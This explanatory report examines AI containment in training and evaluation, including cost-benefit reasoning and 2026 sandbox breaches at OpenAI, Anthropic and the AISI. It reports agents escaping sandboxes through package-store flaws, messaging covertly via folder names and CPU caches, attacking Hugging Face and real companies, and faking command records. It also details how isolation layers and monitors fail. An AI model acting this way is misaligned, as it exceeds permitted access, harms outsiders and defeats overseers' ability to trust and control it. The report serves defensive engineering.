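Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that its model is Critical (*q* = 0.1), and that containment would cost $200 million in engineering, computing and delay (*C*) but avoid an expected loss of $5 billion if the model is Critical (*L*). Then *q* × *L* is $500 million, which is more than *C*, so the developer should contain the model even though it is probably not Critical. With these values of *L* and *C*, containment is worthwhile at any *q* above 4 per cent. In practice, "cannot rule it out" then means that the developer has no good evidence that *q*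 is below 4 per cent.

The weak point is *L*. Nobody has a record of accidents with Critical models from which to estimate it, and the answer changes completely over the plausible range:

| Expected loss avoided, *L* | *q* × *L*, with *q* = 0.1 | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $50 million | No |
| $2 billion | $200 million | Break-even |
| $5 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

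When *L* is unknown, the developer can calculate how large it would have to be for *qL* to exceed *C*. With *q* at 0.1, *L* would have to be more than ten times *C*, or $2 billion here. People can debate whether *L* could plausibly be that large without agreeing on an exact figure.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm isn't enough to settle this, because *L* also depends on how likely the harm is. Suppose containment would halve the probability of a $200 billion disaster. If a Critical model in an ordinary environment had a 1 per cent chance of causing the disaster, *L* would be $1 billion and containment would fail the test. At 4 per cent, *L* would be $4 billion and containment would pass easily. The dispute is then about a probability of a few per cent, which current evaluations cannot measure.

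The developer should also use the average value of *L* rather than the most likely one. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the loss avoided is $500 million and a 10 per cent chance that it is $50 billion, the most likely value gives a *q* × *L* of only $50 million. The average is $5.45 billion, which gives $545 million and reverses the decision. A small chance of a very large loss can account for most of the average, so uncertainty about *L* often favours containment, though not always. Someone who can make up any disaster, however improbable, can justify any expense, so the developer should have to describe how the model would cause the loss and why containment would prevent it.

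The developer also has reason to act early because it can relax containment if later tests show that the model is less capable than it feared, but it cannot undo a breach. It should count everyone's losses, which also favours early action, but it has an incentive to count only its own because it pays for containment while outsiders would bear much of the loss from a breach. If the company in the first example counted only the tenth of the $5 billion that it would have to pay itself, *q* × *L* would fall to $50 million and it would carry on as before.

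OpenAI has not published a value for *q* or *L*. It based the phrase "cannot rule out" on strong test results and expert assessments, so its *q* was presumably well above the few per cent in the example. This also limits how much Irregular's doubts matter to the August decision, because OpenAI could have been right to isolate Astra while the question was open, even if Astra turned out to be just short of Critical.

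### Crossing a threshold during training

A model's abilities grow during training, but developers test it only at intervals, usually on a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one stage). Between tests, it can cross a threshold without anyone knowing. OpenAI measured Astra's abilities in early August, but the model must have had them before then. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had already tightened controls on training and evaluation because of the Hugging Face breach, so the model had some protection before its rating triggered it.

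The gap matters little for the release requirements at High, because OpenAI can finish testing before release, but it matters much more for the development safeguards at Critical. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly allows for risk assessment during development, which "may take place" throughout a model's life. Neither rule guarantees that OpenAI will test a model before it reaches Critical.

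The usual remedy is an alarm set below the threshold. Suppose a developer treats a score of 80 on some test as the danger line, the score rises by at most 2 points a day, the developer tests every 7 days, and results take another 3 days. A model that scores just under the alarm level could train for 10 more days before the developer learns anything new, and could gain 20 points in that time. The alarm therefore has to be at 60 or lower. In general, the margin should be at least

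fastest daily gain × (days between tests + days to get results).

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, offers a template based on this idea, in which developers repeatedly test a system against "pre-hazard" thresholds during development. DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels could serve a similar purpose in the areas they cover.

An alarm of this kind still depends on steady progress. A model's measured ability can jump without further training if someone gives it better tools or finds a better way to prompt it. It is safer to choose the environment before training starts. If the previous model was High and the developer expects the next one to be much stronger, it can train the new model in the secure environment from the first day and relax the controls if the forecast proves wrong. OpenAI's framework supports this approach, since it calls for extreme caution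 with models that the company forecasts will reach Critical, as well as those that already have.

### Harm from models below every threshold

A model can also do damage without reaching any threshold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not include Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that year because their environment had internet access by mistake, so they did not technically have to escape a sandbox. A much weaker model could delete a customer's database if its environment contained the password.

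Capability thresholds miss such cases partly by design. OpenAI sets its thresholds to catch severe harm. An intrusion that cost another company $50 million would be serious for that company but thousands of times too small to count. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover smaller harms. A developer that treated "below Critical" as permission to use its ordinary environment would be misusing the threshold.

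A developer needs a second trigger, based on the environment, because harm also depends on what a model can reach. The developer should ask whether the model can run code, whether it has outbound access, and which passwords and systems it can reach. If the answers are worrying, or if nobody knows them, the environment is inadequate whatever the model's rating.

OpenAI moved partly in this direction in August. It applied its strictest safeguards to all cyber-related workloads, including those without Astra. It also required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated only High. OpenAI still decides some of these cases based on the model's ability, but it no longer waits for a Critical rating.

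The cost comparison also applies here if *q* is the chance that the run causes harm in its present environment. Suppose a test has a 1 per cent chance of causing an intrusion that would cost outsiders $20 million, for an expected loss of $200,000. If the test doesn't need its internet connection, and an engineer can remove that connection for $5,000, the developer should have it removed without waiting for a capability test.

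## What went wrong in the sandboxes of 2026?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AISI disclosed four containment failures. Each involved a network connection that somebody had allowed, overlooked or never checked.

### The package store at OpenAI

OpenAI meant each agent in its ExploitGym runs to work alone in its container, without direct internet access. The way out was the internal package store, OpenAI's own copy of the commercial product Artifactory, because it could fetch files from the internet.

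On 9 July, two agents independently took control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One of them tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. Other agents had reached the internet through the store the day before.

Agents had already gained administrator rights over the store in late June, and their heavy use knocked it offline on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within about a day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. The rebuilt store still connected the sandboxes to the outside world.

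Once out, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They took passwords and keys for its production systems and copied four private code repositories. They also stored stolen material in another company's customer account and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. On 19 July agents broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, although OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents.

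### How separate runs exchanged messages

OpenAI had not given the agents in these runs any way to talk to one another, but they found one because every run used the same Artifactory store. Artifactory keeps copies of the items its users request, and other users can see what it holds. Agents can use any shared list to exchange messages if they can add entries and read each other's.

The practice began by accident during training. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in the store to request it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. OpenAI had given all of them the same password to the store, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw. When OpenAI removed that password in July, agents began writing messages into the names of folders, using only the permissions they needed to install software.

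METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent sent hundreds of work assignments to others. Some agents that had little chance of passing their own task volunteered for experiments that might wreck their run, so that the rest could learn from them.

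The board meant that the runs were no longer independent. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them, and by the following afternoon hundreds of others were building on that discovery. Any given run was therefore much more likely to breach the container on 11 July than on 8 July, although the model was the same.

The message board may also have shaped the model, in which case a leak in May helped produce the agents that broke out in July. The internal research model behind most of the attack was in training during the weeks when agents could already use the store as a message board and a way onto the internet. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the model's training runs.

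### Three accounts of one breach

OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face to reward hacking, saying the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. METR found instead that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret strings that ExploitGym accepts as proof of success, so they had little need to steal answers. But they believed the grader would also read their transcripts and reject a string obtained by the wrong method.

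The agents were wrong about the grader. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed. The disagreement over motive matters in practice because a developer who accepts OpenAI's account would try to hide the answers better, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

The two accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether agents corrupted the records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate an agent's recorded actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which an agent had faked the record of a command or its result. All the fakes were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI and METR may be describing different logs, but the faking METR found is still a failure of containment as Babcock and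 colleagues defined it, because their definition includes keeping developers' observations trustworthy.

METR's review has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model misled them.

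Hugging Face, the victim, has its own timeline of the attack. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised it on his blog, describes five days of methodical intrusion, run from a hijacked computer at an outside provider. Hugging Face refers to "the agent", while METR counted about 700 agents. A victim can reconstruct what attackers did to its systems, but has much less evidence of how many there were or what they wanted. The accounts agree on the basic facts. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also independently found the address of OpenAI's package store.

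### An open connection at Anthropic's partner

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and found a fourth in August. All four happened in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the partner's environment gave them access.

The harm varied:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
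- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Four separate runs attacked this company.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. This happened in January, so the incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

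Anthropic found the first three by searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. It admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. One wrong setting was enough to expose outsiders because the company had no adequate process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed, no monitor that could step in during these runs, and no definition in the prompts of which systems were off limits.

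### A deliberate connection at the AISI

The AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated computer networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. That boundary held, and no agent tried to break it. But the AISI had set no fine-grained limits on where agents could connect on the internet, had not told them to leave real people alone, and had no monitor designed to watch the runs as they happened.

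In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The institute's security team discovered the activity after noticing unusual outgoing traffic.

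Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs.

Supposedly separate runs cooperated here too. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Giving every run its own package store doesn't separate the runs if they can all write to the same public website.

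### An overlooked service at OpenAI

OpenAI's next case came on 20 September, after it had begun to block outbound access across its research clusters. A network service it had overlooked was still reachable.

Staff can easily make this kind of mistake when they have to close many routes one by one. Suppose an environment has 50 services and staff have a 99 per cent chance of closing each one correctly. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that they close all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, so they would leave at least one open about two times in five. This is one reason it is hard to meet Babcock and colleagues' first requirement for a container, that developers know every channel.

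### Tasks without a solution

An open connection explains how a model could reach outsiders, but not why it attacked them. Part of the explanation lies in the tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. They made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others:

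(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

An agent given an impossible task can't earn its reward by doing the work. If it is persistent and has plenty of time, it will start to examine its surroundings.

The figures do not prove that impossible tasks alone drove agents to the board. Hard tasks also keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. A task that was never solved is also not necessarily impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that were never solved. One possible explanation is that models captured the secret string on some of these tasks by another route, and OpenAI's grading counted it as correct.

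Some of the AISI's runs also had faulty tasks, in which a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the permitted scope. Faulty tasks cannot be the whole cause, because agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### Why the models went on

Training can teach a model to break rules when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp through an interface that couldn't set one. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

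Anthropic tested this idea by training a model on 80 real RL environments that allowed reward hacking, then placing it in simulations that drew on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outsiders. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that faulty training environments can produce such conduct, but weaker evidence that they produced it in Anthropic's own incidents, because the company deliberately concentrated the faults in this experiment.

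In July, Anthropic suggested that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment and now identifies two failings. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even if that could cause harm.

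Some of the evidence comes from rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts. When researchers changed the text to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, were also much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that the clues were clear enough but the model had discounted them.

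Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that it lacked permission. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in RL training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, so the company doubts that its environments directly rewarded it. The 80-environment experiment therefore explains the models' recklessness better than it explains their readiness to believe that the internet was fake.

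Clearer instructions would probably have helped Opus 4.7, but clear instructions were not enough at OpenAI, where the prompt told agents to use only the intended flaw. METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

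### Exceptional capability or poor engineering?

Some security practitioners considered these failures ordinary. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that sandboxed agents didn't need a package store with internet access, because people or other agents outside the sandbox could fetch the packages and put them in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests often place a sandbox behind a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. His further comment that there appeared to be no monitoring of the environment at all was too strong, because OpenAI had received alerts before the breach, although it had not stopped the evaluations.

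At least one OpenAI engineer foresaw the danger. In a public talk on sandbox design on 1 July, Abhishek Bhardwaj warned that models might try to take control of their host out of excessive helpfulness. He recommended microVMs, small virtual machines that isolate code more strongly than containers do. OpenAI did not require them across the affected research environment until 20 July. The Stack also cited a Financial Times report that the company had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

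The AISI case prompted similar criticism. Willison (2026) was surprised that the institute had run the agents without any network sandboxing. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that the safety filters were also off.

A week earlier, though, he had concluded from the Hugging Face breach that the best models, without extra guardrails, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found." The release notes for the repaired Artifactory listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff. Hugging Face's security team took an intermediate view. They said a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, but agents could try many more paths and replace a failed one much faster, which makes ordinary weaknesses more dangerous for defenders.

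OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach the first known case of an automated "agent collective" attacking without authorisation. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot". OpenAI has some interest in presenting the attack as extraordinary, since that makes the company look less careless. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. That suspicion doesn't fit the Hugging Face breach well, because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it before OpenAI had linked it to its own models.

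The engineering explanation better accounts for how the models got access to outsiders. At Anthropic's partner and the AISI, the connection was already open, and a much weaker model could have used it. At OpenAI, agents had to find new flaws, but they could reach the internet through those flaws only because the package store was connected to it. Under Keirstead's arrangement, an agent could have taken over a local copy of the packages and still had no internet access. It might have tried to trick whoever fetched the packages, which is harder to rule out.

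Capability better explains what happened next. A weaker model with the same open connection would have been much less likely to get from one stolen credential to the internal systems of a company that was actively defending itself. Greater capability also changes what counts as adequate engineering, and the poor engineering was partly a failure to keep up. The AISI explained that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough as models improved.

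### Failed controls, and how often they fail

| Case | Intended limit | What failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Containers without direct internet access | The package store had outbound access and unknown flaws. All runs shared it. |
| Anthropic's partner, four incidents | An environment without internet access | A wrong setting left the internet open. There was no second layer, and the prompts set no scope. |
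| AISI, July | Virtual machines around the agents, with open internet access | The agents had no detailed network limits or instructions about real targets. No monitor was built to watch the runs. |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Restricted network access | One overlooked network service stayed reachable. |

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often containment fails. Anthropic found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations where it thought internet access was possible. That is one run in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, and neither measures how often a model causes harm when its environment has an unintended opening, which is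 the rate a developer needs.

The AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122, or 8 per cent, is a weak guide to how another model would behave or what a better-controlled test would find. It looks more useful because the setting was the same throughout, but most of the 10 involved one model and the filters were off. Some agents also reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent trials. The dependence was greater at OpenAI, where agents were recruiting one another.

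The number of incidents is uncertain too. Anthropic's first search missed one. OpenAI learned of its agents' role partly because the victim had noticed an attack, and both companies might have missed a quieter one. Other developers may have had incidents that they never found or disclosed. Less serious misconduct seems to be common, because the AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. To estimate how often cheating turns into a breach, developers would have to count every run that had an unintended way out, including those in which the model didn't use it.

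## What must a secure environment isolate?

A sandbox executes the actions a model chooses, as OpenAI explains, but the model usually runs on other servers, which hold its weights and exchange text with the sandbox. When people say that a model has escaped, they usually mean that its commands have taken effect outside the sandbox, even though its weights may not have moved.

Those commands could reach the host machine, the internet, another run, a stored password or the weights, and a barrier protecting one of these does little to protect the others. After July, OpenAI redesigned its research environment to assume that an attacker may gain control of any single workload (a job running on the developer's machines), service or computer, perhaps through a zero-day. The developer then has to ask, for each layer, what an agent could reach after breaking it.

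### Code and its host

A container is a set of restrictions that an operating system places on a program. On Linux, according to The Stack, one mechanism hides other programs, files and networks from the contained program, another limits its processor time and memory, and a third can block some of its requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. But all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so an agent that finds a serious flaw in the kernel may be able to take over the host and every other container on it.

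gVisor, an open-source tool developed at Google, intercepts many of these requests before they reach the host's kernel. An attacker may then have to break gVisor first and the kernel second. A microVM gives each sandbox its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps to separate it from the host. An agent that takes full control of that kernel still controls only a small virtual machine. To get out, it needs another flaw, this time in the software that runs the virtual machines.

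ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own testing agents broke out of virtual machines that autumn. A developer should therefore keep anything useful off the host, including passwords, data from other projects and model weights.

A model's output can also do damage outside the sandbox. If a grader opens a file that the model wrote, a flaw in the grader's file-reading software could let the model's code run on the grader's machine. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for such software too.

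Virtual machines use extra memory and take time to start, because each sandbox has to start its own operating system. If each one needed an extra 100 megabytes and a developer ran 10,000 at once, they would use an extra terabyte of memory. Moving existing work is usually the bigger burden. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly after July, then had to go through its workloads one by one, moving safety and alignment work first. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move.

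### The network

A developer can either block the destinations it knows to be dangerous or block everything except the destinations it has approved. If it blocks only known dangers, a route that somebody forgets stays open, and probably nobody notices. An approved list keeps that route closed, and a researcher soon complains that a task has stopped working.

As part of a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This did not protect the evaluations that went wrong at its outside partner, because a network rule protects only the machines it applies to. OpenAI's plan after July also limits outbound traffic to approved destinations. For high-risk workloads, it adds a second, independent set of network controls around the whole cluster in case the sandbox's controls fail.

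Before a computer can contact a website by name, it has to look up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). On many networks that request goes to an outside server, even though it doesn't look like a connection. The lapse of 20 September involved a DNS misconfiguration. A sealed cluster can avoid the problem by answering such requests itself from a fixed list.

Blocking the network also makes some tasks impossible, and an agent given one of them may try to get around the block. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which the agent couldn't reach. It searched for a long time for another way to finish, then tried to make the package store fetch outside material. Anyone who blocks a connection should also find and remove the tasks that need it. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to confirm, before they begin,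 that every challenge is solvable in principle.

### Indirect routes

A machine with no internet connection is still exposed if it can reach a service that has one, as happened with OpenAI's package store. A firewall that checks each connection separately will allow both the link from the sandbox to the store and the link from the store to the internet. OpenAI calls such paths "transitive".

To find a sandbox's indirect connections, engineers have to trace what each reachable service can reach in turn. If a sandbox can contact five services, each of those can contact ten others, and each of those can contact ten more, there may be 500 machines three steps away, though a list of the sandbox's own permissions would show only the first five services.

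After July, OpenAI reduced the connections around its training and testing environments but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. These are hard to give up because staff need metrics to see whether a run is working, logs to reconstruct what happened, and authentication to establish who or what is making a request. But in almost every one of these services, OpenAI's testing agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access. The company then patched the software, tightened the network limits and told the vendors.

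A developer can isolate, restrict or replace a supporting service. A logging service, for example, could accept only short entries in a fixed format and have no permission to open connections of its own. A package store could become read-only, as Keirstead of LangGuard suggested. OpenAI went further with its own package store, first blocking access from the affected research environment and then removing the store from that environment. These measures are less convenient for researchers, who may find a new software package missing or have to wait for somebody to review it.

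### Who can change the network rules

Many firewalls are programs on the machine they protect, so anyone with administrator rights on that machine can switch them off. A compromised workload may have those rights, so the developer should enforce network limits on separate equipment that the workload can't administer. In July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's direct connection even though the agent controlled its virtual machine, presumably because the controls ran outside that machine.

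Cloud computing adds another weakness, because a cloud network consists largely of settings that software can change. If the account that runs a workload can also edit firewall rules or create machines with public internet addresses, an agent with that account can create a new opening in the boundary with a valid request. OpenAI has added controls meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries or creating new outbound paths.

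A developer can check a design by assuming that the agent has every permission available on its machine, then asking which connections it still can't make. If a connection is blocked only by a setting that the agent could change, the design relies on the agent's compliance and doesn't enforce the boundary.

Isolation slows down researchers who used to fix their own connection problems. If another team takes a day to approve each change and a project needs ten changes one after another, the project loses two working weeks. People will look for ways around such a slow process, as the 2017 containment guidelines predicted, so fast approvals are worth funding.

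### Separate runs

Each run should start in a fresh sandbox with its own temporary storage, which the developer destroys afterwards. Shared services should be read-only where possible, so that agents can't use them as another message board. This slows some research, because runs can't reuse one another's downloads or partial results unless staff copy them across.

Some tasks require several agents to work together, and OpenAI provides a collaboration tool for them. Under the rules it described in October, only authorised agents may communicate. The developer must still isolate each group working on a task from all the other groups.

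Virtual machines on the same computer are hard to isolate completely because they share a processor. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that in OpenAI's tests, agents on separate virtual machines exchanged secrets through this shared hardware, without any network connection or shared file. OpenAI responded by adding checks for such communication to its monitoring. Even a very slow channel matters when the message is short, since one bit per second is enough to send a 40-character password in less than six minutes.

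Giving every run its own computer would close this channel between runs, but a developer that normally hosts 50 sandboxes on each computer would need 50 times as many computers. A cheaper rule is to keep runs with different permissions on different hardware. If an offline run shares a processor with a run that has an approved internet connection, the offline run could reach the internet indirectly through the other.

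### Passwords and keys

An agent can use any password stored in its sandbox, even for purposes the developer didn't intend. Anthropic tells evaluators to keep the keys to the model's API (the interface through which other software uses the model) outside the test environment. One way to do this is to have the sandbox send requests without a key to a small program, called a proxy, which adds the key and forwards them to the service. The agent can then use the service during the run but can't take the key elsewhere.

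The proxy also has to limit which requests it forwards. If the key permits both reading and deleting files, and the proxy forwards every request, the AI system can still delete files without seeing the key.

Unlike the shared password for OpenAI's package store, separate keys let staff trace a request to one run and cancel that run's access without stopping the others. Keys should also expire. If a task has a two-hour limit, a key that works for three hours leaves some margin, and a stolen copy is useless by the next day. This requires extra engineering from the researcher and can make runs fail when a key expires too soon.

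No developer can remove every password from an agent's reach, because other people publish theirs by mistake. The agents in July used credentials they had found on the public internet. A saved copy of the web may contain such credentials too. They are harmless while the agent cannot reach outside systems, but a developer can search the copy for them before using it, in case another control fails.

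### The model weights

The machines that execute a model's commands don't need its weights, so a secure environment should keep them separate from the machines that use the weights to run the model. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox then still has to cross another boundary before it can copy the model. The servers that hold the weights should accept only the few kinds of request that a run needs.

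Accounts are another way into the environment. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated systems with standing (always active) access to machines that contain weights. Automated accounts deserve as much attention as human ones because an agent may be working under one. A researcher without standing access has to request access for each job, which is tedious when the job is to compare 20 checkpoints.

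Weights are large, which helps the defender. A connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second could send out one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits all outbound traffic to one megabyte a second, the same copy takes more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice. OpenAI's new controls include detection based on how much data leaves through approved connections. A volume limit won't protect outsiders from an attack, though, because a harmful command may be only a few hundred characters long.

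After an incident, the developer also has to find every copy of the model's weights. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had locked down the weights of the model family behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but six days later it found another checkpoint of that family still running. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys so that old keys would no longer open the files.

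### When two layers fail together

An agent can break one control, keep what it has gained and work on the next one later, unless someone rebuilds the first in the meantime. Agents had administrator rights over OpenAI's package store for more than a week before the company took it offline. OpenAI is therefore too optimistic about timing when it argues that, if a developer uses several independent controls, attackers "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite". It is also too easy to assume that the controls are independent.

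Suppose an environment has two layers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during an evaluation. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of the first layer's failures have a cause that also defeats the second, such as a stolen administrator account that controls both. In the other 95 per cent, the second layer still fails only 1 time in 1,000. The chance that both fail becomes

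(0.001 × 0.05) + (0.001 × 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000051,

or about 1 in 20,000. Both layers are as reliable as before, but a double failure is about 50 times more likely. Over 1,000 independent evaluations, the chance of at least one double failure rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

| Share of first-layer failures that also defeat the second | Chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
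| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |

Almost all the risk in the 5 per cent case comes from the shared cause. If the developer made the second layer ten times better against everything else, the chance of a double failure would still be about 1 in 20,000. Reducing the shared failures from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would cut that chance by a factor of more than four.

Two layers of isolation can fail for the same mundane reason. Two firewalls may take their rules from the same file, run the same software, or depend on one engineer's mistaken idea of what a service does. With AI agents, there is another reason to doubt that the layers fail independently. The same agent attacks both, and an agent skilled enough to break the first is more likely than average to break the second. Nobody has good figures for the size of this effect, so a developer that multiplies two small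 probabilities of failure should treat the product as the best case.

### OpenAI's offline web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026) describes a more drastic change to the network layer. The company removed live internet access for all frontier models during training and built what it calls an "offline world". The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms that training resumed under these restrictions on 1 October, after the pause that followed the September lapse.

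The models get a large indexed collection of saved web content and simulated versions of the web instead of the live internet. They keep their browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but none of these connects to a live site. A model can still practise searching, following links and using applications, and any destructive action affects only OpenAI's copy.

The collection of pages has to exist before the run begins. A cache that fetches missing pages on demand is still a live connection, because it sends requests to the outside site. OpenAI had learned this in May, when some of its research workloads could reach internet content through a centrally controlled service called WebCache. Agents used that service to write to accounts on Hugging Face.

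Saved pages don't change between runs, so researchers can repeat a test under the same conditions, which was one of Babcock and colleagues' requirements for a container. But saved pages go out of date, and they can't respond to actions that nobody anticipated. A task that needs a page missing from the collection becomes impossible, with the risks that impossible tasks bring. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, which relays a TechCrunch report, points out that nobody yet knows how well this kind of training will work compared with training on the open internet.

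OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't require the internet. The evaluations that do are presumably those that measure how a model behaves on live sites. The rules for exceptions are clearest in OpenAI's August technical report. High-risk or untrusted workloads must have no direct or indirect internet access. They may use only the cached service, and only when a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads may also use the service, and may fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the individual case and applies the same security controls.

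Approving exceptions case by case is a weak safeguard unless the approver has a standard to apply. A useful exception would name the destination, the reason, the person responsible and the end date. Otherwise approvals accumulate, and after a year there may be so many exceptions that the rule no longer describes the network accurately.

OpenAI says it must always be able to prevent "unauthorized, arbitrary access to the live internet". This narrow aim leaves room for authorised access, and perhaps for a limited leak through a supporting service. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that the restriction will last only until OpenAI's safeguards "justify broader internet access".

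### Anthropic's evaluators and the AISI

Anthropic internally follows the same rules it wrote for organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Under these rules, the test environment by default has no internet access and can contact only the model's API. The evaluator must verify this configuration before every evaluation, which addresses the failure at Anthropic's partner.

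A sandbox that can reach only one API can still send queries to the internet if that API offers a web search tool that runs on the provider's servers. The evaluator would have to disable or restrict the tool.

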